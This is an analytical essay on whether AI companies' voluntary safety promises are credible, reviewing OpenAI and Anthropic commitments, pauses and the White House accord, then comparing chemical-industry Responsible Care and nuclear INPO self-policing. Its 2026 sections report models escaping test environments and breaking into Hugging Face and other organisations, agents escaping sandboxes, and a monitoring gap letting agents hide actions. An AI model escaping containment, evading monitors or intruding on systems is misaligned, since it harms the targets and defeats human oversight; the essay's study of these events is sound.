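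Reputation can make a safety promise believable without any formal penalty if the firm expects to need other people's trust for a long time. Suppose keeping the promise costs $300 million and public trust earns the firm $100 million a year. At a 10% interest rate, that income is worth $1 billion today if it continues indefinitely, so a 30% chance of losing it means an expected loss of $300 million, enough to cover the cost of keeping the promise. If the firm expects trust to matter for only three more years, the income is worth less than $300 million, and the same risk means an expected loss of less than $90 million.

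Raub calls it a "golden opportunity" when the gain from cheating is so large that later punishment cannot deter it. A company that believes it is about to take a decisive lead may see its situation this way. Reputation is therefore likely to be weakest as a deterrent during the kind of race that makes safety promises important. Schelling notes that reputation also depends on others knowing both the original commitment and what finally happened.

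### Why employees and outsiders may disagree

Employees often know whether a team skipped a test or moved a threshold, while outsiders may see only the finished product. So staff may doubt a promise that looks strong on paper, or trust leaders whom the public has no reason to believe. But their trust is not always better informed than the public's, because people who join a company tend to share its outlook and many see only their own part of the work.

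Employees can also punish a breach by leaving. If 40 essential researchers would resign and each costs $10 million to replace, the company would lose $400 million. With a 90% chance that they find out, the expected loss is $360 million, enough to make the company keep the promise in the example. This works without a court or regulator, as long as the researchers care more about the promise than about their colleagues, their pay or the project. But loyalty to a leader can also weaken the people who try to check that leader, as when OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023 to bring back their chief executive.

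Employees may have too much to lose by leaving. Raub's main example of a hostage is an employee who buys a house near a new job, which reassures the employer because quitting would then be expensive. Unvested shares or a visa tied to the job give an AI company similar assurance that a researcher will stay. The company may then be able to punish a departure more severely than the researcher can punish a broken promise, which makes a threat to resign less believable.

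People who can act together have more influence. adambrown.info's *greif milgrom and weingast coordination commitment and enforcement*, a set of notes on research into medieval trade, describes how rulers wanted foreign merchants to trust their promises of protection. A single merchant who stayed away did little harm to a ruler who broke those promises, but a guild could organise all its members to stay away, so rulers gained by encouraging guilds. Trade grew after guilds formed. The notes treat this as evidence that guilds were not merely cartels, though some later became cartels. A company that wants its staff to believe its safety promises may likewise gain by making it easier for them to object together.

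## Have AI companies kept their safety promises?

AI companies have made enough safety promises since 2023 for outsiders to compare the promises with what the companies did. For the main ones, the table gives the answers to two of the five questions, on the trigger and on outside checks. The answers to the other three hardly differ between promises. The company usually judged for itself whether it had met the terms, the promise set no penalty for a breach, and the company could drop or rewrite it without anyone's consent.

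| Promise | Trigger | What happened | Who outside could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | A model more powerful than the current frontier | Companies showed public evidence for 53% of the commitments' parts on average | Anyone, but only from what companies published |
| OpenAI, 2023: a fifth of its computing power for alignment research | None, only a four-year period | OpenAI dissolved the team within a year | Nobody |
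| Anthropic, 2023: stop training if safeguards fall behind | Results of Anthropic's own tests | Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026 | Anyone could compare versions of the policy, but not check the tests |
| Seoul commitments, 2024: publish a safety framework | A date, February 2025 | Many signatories published, some late or not at all | Anyone |
| OpenAI: halt development at the "Critical" level | OpenAI's judgement of a model's abilities | Partial pause in August 2026 | Nobody in full |
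| White House accord, September 2026 | None, since the duties are continuous | Too early to tell | An outside auditor |
| Anthropic, November 2026: delay pretraining until safeguards improve | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | Delay in progress | Evaluators inside the company, if they have access |
| Anthropic, November 2026: wait 14 days before using a new model to improve its successors | The end of training | Too early to tell | The same evaluators |

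### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models with outside help, protect unreleased models from theft, share information about risks and report publicly on what their models can do. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in 2024.

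*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores companies on each, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The 16 companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple came last with 13%.

These figures are based on published evidence, although the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments. A company with good security that publishes nothing about it scores the same as a company with none. This matters most for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 17%. (The researchers also give 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores they describe.) The researchers accept that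 full disclosure of security measures would help thieves. But for each security indicator, at least one company published enough to meet it, so the others could probably have published something without much harm.

Other scores are probably too generous. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The total also weights every indicator equally, so a training scheme for workers counts as much as a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model.

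Two researchers scored every company separately and at first agreed on only 76% of the 480 judgements, largely because the commitments were vague. If careful readers disagree about a quarter of the cases, a company can sincerely believe it has kept a promise that its critics think it has broken.

The results do not show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. All 16 companies met the indicator for reporting their models' capabilities, which they would do anyway to sell the models. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, gave enough evidence that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse and harmful content. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten, but they are among the largest developers and had more to report. The researchers recommend that companies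 publish what they did to keep each promise within six months of making it. That would at least have let readers tell new work from old.

### Publishing a framework and following it

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Outsiders could easily check whether companies kept the first promise. By March 2025, about 20 companies had signed, and METR, an evaluation nonprofit, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks. xAI published a draft in time, promised a final version within three months and took about six.

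Outsiders can check the second part only if a company reveals its test results. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, because Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. Google had called the release experimental and said it was honouring its commitments. The dispute was over what counted as a release and how soon the company had to publish a report, which the signatories had not settled.

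In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the grades that a panel of outside experts gave eight AI companies for their conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control over AI more intelligent than people. The grades reflect the panel's view of what companies ought to do, so a company can keep every promise it has made and still receive a poor grade. They also predate the events of 2026, which tested the promises much harder.

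### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. In May 2024 both leaders of the team left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that his researchers had sometimes struggled for computing power. Fortune soon reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests.

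OpenAI's promise was less exact than the percentage suggests. The company did not say whether the team would get its share every year or in total by the end of the fourth year. The phrase "to date" also limited the promise to a share of OpenAI's computing power in 2023, so the amount would not grow as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's computing power grew fivefold, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 4% of the new total, and the company could still claim to have kept its word.

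Nobody outside OpenAI could see who was using its chips, and the people who allocated them also had products to deliver. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and some may have lost an internal argument. But Leike had led the team and complained under his own name, so his account is unusually good evidence of how research managers treated a safety promise. A public schedule showing just the team's quarterly share of computing power would have revealed the shortfall much earlier.

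### Why Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined safety levels for increasingly dangerous models and the safeguards each level would require. Anthropic promised to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. This promise was much stronger than most because it linked a kind of test result to a specific consequence. But Anthropic designed the tests, ran them and decided what the results meant, and its board could amend the policy.

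In May 2025 Anthropic decided that it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons, so it applied the third level of safeguards in its safety policy for the first time. The policy therefore influenced a launch, but shortly beforehand Anthropic had loosened the security standard for that level, which no longer required it to stop some of its own employees from stealing a model.

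Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to stop. Anthropic now says it would delay development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The delay would last until the company had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost that lead. In place of the pledge, Anthropic committed to publishing safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

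Anthropic gave several reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors raced ahead. The company also said that its tests often gave ambiguous results, and that one company could probably not meet the strictest security standards without government help. It had hoped its policy would encourage legislation, but governments had been slow to act.

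Chris Painter, who works on policy at METR, welcomed the plan for more public reporting. But he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that goes slowly while its rival races gets the worst result, so Kaplan's argument is reasonable. But Anthropic knew about its competitors in 2023 and promised to stop anyway. The change also fits the pattern Kydland and Prescott described, in which a plan looks best until the time comes to carry it out. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports a post by Amodei saying that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models, its most capable at the time, in the same month it changed the policy. No public evidence shows that the old pledge would have required the company to stop training these models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic changed its mind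 because of better arguments or because the old promise was about to become hard to keep.

The new condition is harder to check than the old one because companies do not publish how far ahead they are. Amodei puts the gap between American companies at no more than a few months, so a company could plausibly describe almost any lead as too small to justify a delay. In June, Anthropic also pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches commented that the company would never have to keep this pledge, since at least one rival would always refuse.

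Yet Anthropic then held back the Mythos models from general release until June 2026. Constantin reports that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them until stronger safeguards were ready. A company can evidently show restraint after weakening its promise to do so, but its staff and the public then have to rely on its judgement each time.

The restraint also had limited effects. Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Constantin adds that by October Anthropic itself said GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The four months of restraint probably gave defenders some time to repair their systems. But the best argument for Anthropic's change of policy is that one company's caution can lose its value this quickly.

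### What OpenAI promised to do at the Critical level

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two risk levels, High and Critical, and a High rating requires safeguards before release. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025 and removed persuasion from the dangers it covers. Fortune (2025) quotes one critic who accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see an update. The revision also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic adopted a similar escape clause ten months later.

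In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model with a High rating for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards that the company's own framework required to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model lacked. Fortune (2026) points out that a new California law requires large AI companies to follow their own published frameworks, so whether OpenAI read that phrase correctly had become a legal question.

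The same dispute returned on a larger scale in July, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had promised that if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Under its framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

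Several safety experts thought the models had reached that level, as Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the framework supported this, since the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he conceded that the wording left room for doubt. The first definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the public did not know how severe these had been. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the attack did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked.

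OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. The company had good reason to finish its investigation before making a formal finding. But a promise to stop at a danger level does little if work can continue for weeks while the company decides whether a model has reached that level.

### Two pauses and a shelved release

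On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of its AI training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold, while smaller runs, evaluations and product work continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI also said that an unreleased model, Astra, presented a Critical cybersecurity risk but had played no part in the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the finding more cautiously, saying that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold.

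OpenAI only partly kept its pledge to halt further development, because it halted only some of it. But read strictly, the pledge required less than most people would assume. OpenAI had to stop only until it had specified adequate safeguards, which a company can do on paper long before it puts them in place. OpenAI also added monitoring and isolated its test environments more tightly. By its own account in *Path to Astra*, it restarted the largest run on 28 August and formally declared Astra Critical on 1 September. It began releasing the model two days later, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted.

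The pause cost money. OpenAI said its new controls would increase the computing needs of parts of its training by about 20% on average, and that it had "incurred great cost". Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The 20% increase is a more serious sacrifice because it lasts as long as the controls do.

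At the same time, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because, it told reporters, models were approaching or reaching the critical levels the framework describes. Most of the framework dated from 2023, so there was reason to revise it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, a gap that a better framework might close. But a company is most tempted to weaken a threshold when its models are reaching it, and no outsider had to approve the new text.

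OpenAI had also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports. This might bring safety work closer to the people who train models, but it could also leave nobody whose main job is to tell research managers that a model has crossed a risk threshold.

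A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended the training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that agents found new flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, then published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October.

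The pause seems useful, because OpenAI found and fixed real weaknesses. But outsiders learned the conditions for restarting only after the company had judged that it met them. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told both organisations it had repaired everything that affected its safeguards for released products, but they had not verified the repairs.

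On 28 September, during the September pause, OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports OpenAI's explanation that it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. No published threshold required this decision. It is probably the best evidence in OpenAI's record that safety staff can affect a launch, though only the company knows how bad the test results were, and if they were bad enough, releasing the model would have been commercially foolish too.

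### Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company wanted to slow down enough to steer safely and that stopping altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams advancing its models to safety projects, including alignment. The company had no security incident to respond to. Amodei said he would extend the delay if necessary.

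If a rival is three months behind, the six-week delay gives up half the company's lead. Moving the staff may be the stronger signal, because colleagues can see who has changed teams, and a company that only wanted publicity could have changed the date without moving its researchers.

Outsiders cannot check the original date or the progress that Anthropic expects by January. But Tech Trenches, otherwise a severe critic, believes the company did delay something, because the October prospectus also mentioned the delay and a false statement there carries legal risk. Securities law therefore gives outsiders more reason to believe the prospectus than the essay.

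Anthropic's other new promise is more exact. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research that would make future models more capable. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) notes that Amodei presented the wait as experimental and as a first step towards a legal speed limit. The fixed period leaves little room for dispute, and anyone with a log of which projects used the model could check whether Anthropic kept its word.

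Anthropic has not promised to publish such a log. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that the company draws the line between this work and capabilities research. That line can be hard to draw even in good faith. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also makes the model a better research assistant. Because the wait is an experiment, Anthropic can also end it without breaking a promise.

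Other restraints on releases are less clear. Headlines about Anthropic's pause could easily lead readers to think it was wider than it was. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models but has continued to release updated ones in recent months. Tech Trenches describes the pause as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic improves the filters that catch misuse.

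Amodei also writes in his essay that he believes AI can be built safely, and he promises that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends on the company's own beliefs, which outsiders cannot observe. thezvi complains that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would find out that it could not.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. Trump called it morally binding, but the government cannot enforce it in court.

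The 2023 commitments did not provide for checking whether companies kept them, so an outside auditor is an improvement. The auditor's value will depend on who chooses it, what it can see and whether it may publish an unfavourable report. The accord still has no penalty beyond bad publicity. The other signatories can do little if one stops complying, since a rival's breach would give each of them a reason to do the same. Scripps News notes that Amodei's November essay went further than the accord by asking for mandatory testing.

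The accord may also help companies argue that legislation is unnecessary. It should soon become clear in Washington whether they use it this way. Anthropic publicly supports strict rules, but a draft bill it had been promoting in Congress fits awkwardly with that position. According to Tech Trenches, the version that leaked in October would have overridden some state safety rules. Six weeks later, Amodei's essay said federal law should mostly leave such rules alone.

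### How much a costly pause proves

A pause is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have been less likely to pause. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. After a public scandal, a sincere company might pause 90% of the time, and an insincere one 60% of the time to calm regulators and customers. A pause should then raise the observer's confidence in the company's sincerity from 50% to only 60%. If nobody is watching, a sincere company might pause 50% of the time and an insincere one 5% of the time. A pause should then raise the observer's confidence to about 91%.

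The numbers are invented, but they help to rank the events of 2026. OpenAI's August pause followed an attack that had alarmed the public, so it is fairly weak evidence of sincerity, although the company denied that its new controls were a direct reaction to the attack. No incident of its own prompted Anthropic to delay its next model, and the delay appeared in the prospectus before it was mentioned in an essay, but by then the whole industry was under pressure to slow down. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is better evidence because it came months before the attack on Hugging Face. The company still had something to gain, though, because calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its power.

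Companies also chose how long to pause. OpenAI's two pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and each ended when the company decided its repairs were good enough. OpenAI's agents did find serious security holes, and if engineers can close such holes in 11 days, a longer pause would only waste time. But a company under pressure to restart will also tend to decide that 11 days were enough, and an outsider who sees only the dates cannot tell whether the repairs or the pressure ended the pause.

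Outsiders have often relied on someone other than the developer to learn what went wrong. KTVU reports that Hugging Face itself detected the July intrusion, about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. By contrast, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced that its models had broken into three organisations. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic and OpenAI deserve some credit for volunteering embarrassing information, though they did so after Hugging Face had made the danger public.

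Employees can judge a pause better than outsiders because they know whether a training run stopped and whether colleagues really moved to safety work. A pause can therefore convince them without convincing anyone outside the company. That may be why Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, gave the companies only partial credit after both OpenAI and Anthropic paused. In a September interview with Fortune (2026), he called the slowdowns a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic had by then moved about 150 product engineers to security work and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Adler objected that companies were deciding to slow down case by case, so nobody could know in advance when they would do it again.

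## What did self-policing achieve in the chemical and nuclear industries?

AI companies made their safety promises too recently for anyone to measure the results. Chemical manufacturers and American nuclear power companies promised to police themselves decades ago, each after a disaster, so researchers can now study what happened to pollution, accidents and plant performance. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission recommended both industries as examples for offshore drillers. Its co-chairman, Bob Graham, said that both had set up organisations "to assure the highest standards of safety", as quoted in NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), a nuclear industry blog. The evidence supports his claim much better for nuclear power than for chemicals.

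### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a gas that killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the whole industry's reputation because, according to polls, people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A careful company could therefore do little to protect its own name. In the United States, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

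The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that the main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted in the late 1980s and made a condition of membership. By 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, describes the American rules. Six codes covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, and the safe use of products. They contained more than 100 practices but set no required level of performance. For example, a company had to reduce its waste but could choose by how much, and using less office paper might satisfy the code. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive.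 One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association said it would expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone.

Activists tested whether companies were making their safety and environmental policies public, as the programme required. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, describe how the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member facilities in 1992 with nine questions. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the required information. The association had introduced reviews by other chemical companies in 1996, but the reviewers did not look for violations of regulations. The early programme did poorly on nearly all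 of the five questions to ask about a safety promise.

### Did members pollute less?

Since 1987 American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. In 1990, 130 of the firms were in Responsible Care, and the rest served as the comparison group.

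The researchers gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They also measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below the amount they estimated was normal for its size and product type. Without this adjustment, a large fibre factory would look worse than a small gas bottler even if it were better run.

Firms that joined were larger and better known, and they polluted more than their size and products would predict. After 1990 their emissions, relative to similar facilities, also improved more slowly than those of non-members. The difference was 0.045 a year on a scale where 1 is roughly the normal spread between facilities. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about saying that membership did harm but more confident that it had not helped.

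By their figures, non-members' yearly reductions in total emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points from 1990, and members' by less than 2. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction without having done better than firms that promised nothing. But the statistical models explained only a small part of the variation in improvement, and members may simply have reported their emissions more fully.

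The main difficulty is that firms chose whether to join. If firms that found it hard to cut pollution were more likely to join, a simple comparison would make the programme look responsible for their difficulties. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, and joining also brings in its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey should not by itself change pollution in Louisiana, so a change there can reasonably count as an effect of membership.

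This method assumes that Dow does not carry cleaner technology from one plant to the other. It probably does sometimes, but that would make members look better than they should, and the researchers found the opposite. In their 2013 article, which covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants on average were cutting this pollution by 4% a year, so the increase cancelled about four years of progress. An earlier draft, with fewer plants, found a 7–9% increase in air pollution per employee, but only in some versions of the analysis. The exact size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither the draft nor the article found that the average member polluted less.

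### Why joining could make a firm worse

Lenox discusses two economic problems in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004). Adverse selection occurs when a scheme attracts firms with bad records, which gain most from a respectable label. An association that expels nobody cannot keep them out. Moral hazard occurs when members make less effort because nobody checks them. Adverse selection can explain why members polluted more before joining, but moral hazard is needed to explain why a plant's pollution would rise after its owner joined.

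Membership did bring some protection from outside scrutiny. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members received fewer planned visits from federal workplace safety inspectors, which do not depend on a facility's recent conduct. The visits may also have been more lenient. Officials treated the label as a sign of good behaviour, although members' pollution records gave them little reason to. A government that eases inspections for companies with a safety framework could make the same mistake. The study does not show that lighter inspection caused the extra pollution, because these inspectors look at dangers to workers, not at emissions.

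### Accidents went the other way

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, also found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. Pairing members with similar non-members gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants, which would still save about $180 million a year.

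Self-interest may explain the contrast with pollution. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, injures its staff and stops production, while much of the harm from steady emissions falls on people outside the plant. A manager who already wants to avoid explosions will use good advice on how to do so, which the codes and workshops supplied. The same manager has less reason to act on advice about emissions if nobody checks.

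The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues looked at accidents between 1995 and 2010 and found no significant advantage for members, either because the early gains had run out or because the rest of the industry had caught up.

### Outside certification changed little

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". The association approved compulsory outside certification in 2002. Members had to pass a first audit between 2005 and 2007 and renew the certificate every three years. King's later article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, cites a federal report that credited the pair's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

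A later study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. It found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically discernible effect on accidents among 1,136 facilities.

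Both studies could have missed a small improvement, but certification might plausibly have achieved little. The auditors certified that a company had a management system for setting and reviewing goals, not that it had reached any particular level of emissions. By 2002 American law also required much of what the programme asked, so non-members had to do many of the same things. And an auditor's report puts little pressure on a company if the association is reluctant to expel anyone.

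### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A commission appointed by President Carter recommended that the industry set its own standards and check that they were met, and within the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The utilities fund INPO, and every company that runs a commercial reactor is a member.

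According to Oil & Gas Journal, an INPO inspection team has about 20 members, some of them INPO's own inspectors and others on loan from the industry, and spends five or six weeks at a plant. At the time of the 2010 oil spill, INPO visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every 24 months. That is 33 visits a year, which would take roughly 70 people working full time. The inspectors on loan know where an operator might hide a problem, and they take useful ideas back to their own plants.

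INPO gives each plant a numerical grade and keeps it confidential. The chief executive has to attend the meeting where inspectors present their findings, as Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) explains, and the heads of poorly performing companies have to answer to their peers. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, report 100% attendance at the annual conference of chief executives. A bad INPO grade reaches the top of a company directly, whereas a research manager's complaint about safety can get lost on the way up.

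Because INPO keeps its findings and grades secret, staff may speak more frankly to inspectors, but the public cannot use the grades to tell good plants from bad ones. INPO is also not fully detached from the companies it judges, because its board consists of chief executives and other senior executives. However, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists independence from the board, the members and the regulator among the reasons for its success.

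Ellis also lists insurance rates, which give a company a financial reason to care about its grade. The blogger Jack Devanney says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He traces INPO's creation to the Price-Anderson Act, under which all reactor owners must contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than its own insurance covers. He probably exaggerates the Act's influence in 1979, when the maximum contribution was only $5 million per reactor. Owners had more to lose if an accident turned the public against nuclear power, which could have cost each of them a plant worth hundreds of millions.

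INPO has no legal power over its members, according to *Nuclear Regulation*, a 1991 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, inspects them and fines companies that break its rules, and GAO found that it did not routinely use INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. INPO has given the NRC its private assessments when a company did not respond. By 2000 it had done so only twice in about 20 years, according to King and Lenox, and in one case the NRC ordered a plant to shut down. Every chief executive still knew that INPO could disclose its assessments again.

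### Did INPO make reactors safer?

The best-known account of INPO's early years is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title refers to the utilities' belief that a serious accident at any plant would endanger them all. Rees, who conducted well over a hundred interviews, describes safety practices before Three Mile Island as appalling and credits INPO with much of the change that followed. His interviews show how the pressure worked, but the people he spoke to could not know how plants would have fared without INPO.

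Later studies can't easily answer that question, because there are no non-members to compare members with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make this point about concentrated industries generally, where almost every firm joins a scheme at the same time. Nuclear self-policing has a better record than Responsible Care, but the evidence for that record is therefore weaker.

Nuclear plants' performance did improve a great deal. In 1980, U.S. reactors produced on average about 56% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. That share rose to about 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. This figure mainly measures reliability, though plants that often break down are seldom safe. Changes other than self-policing also contributed. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that selling reactors to companies in competitive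 markets, and grouping them under fewer owners, raised their operating efficiency by about 10%.

Accidents are a more direct measure, but there have been very few. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and have since run for more than 4,000 without another of that kind. If the true rate had stayed at one accident per 500 reactor-years, the chance of such a long quiet period would be about 1 in 3,000. But a rate can't be estimated reliably from one accident, and if the true rate had always been one per 5,000 reactor-years, the chance would be about 45%. If the earlier rate was close to one per 500, something very likely improved, but INPO, stricter NRC rules and new equipment all arrived within the same few years, so the accident record can't separate their effects.

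In one near miss in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Inspectors from INPO and the NRC had visited the plant for years without catching the damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety record, has compared problems found by companies with those found by the regulator. In *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary*, it argues that replacing the NRC's engineering inspections with companies' self-assessments would make plants less safe.

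### What differed between the two

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | Responsible Care since 2005 | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company itself, later with voluntary peer reviews | Outside auditors | Teams of experienced operators |
| What they check | Progress on management practices | The management system | How people run the plant |
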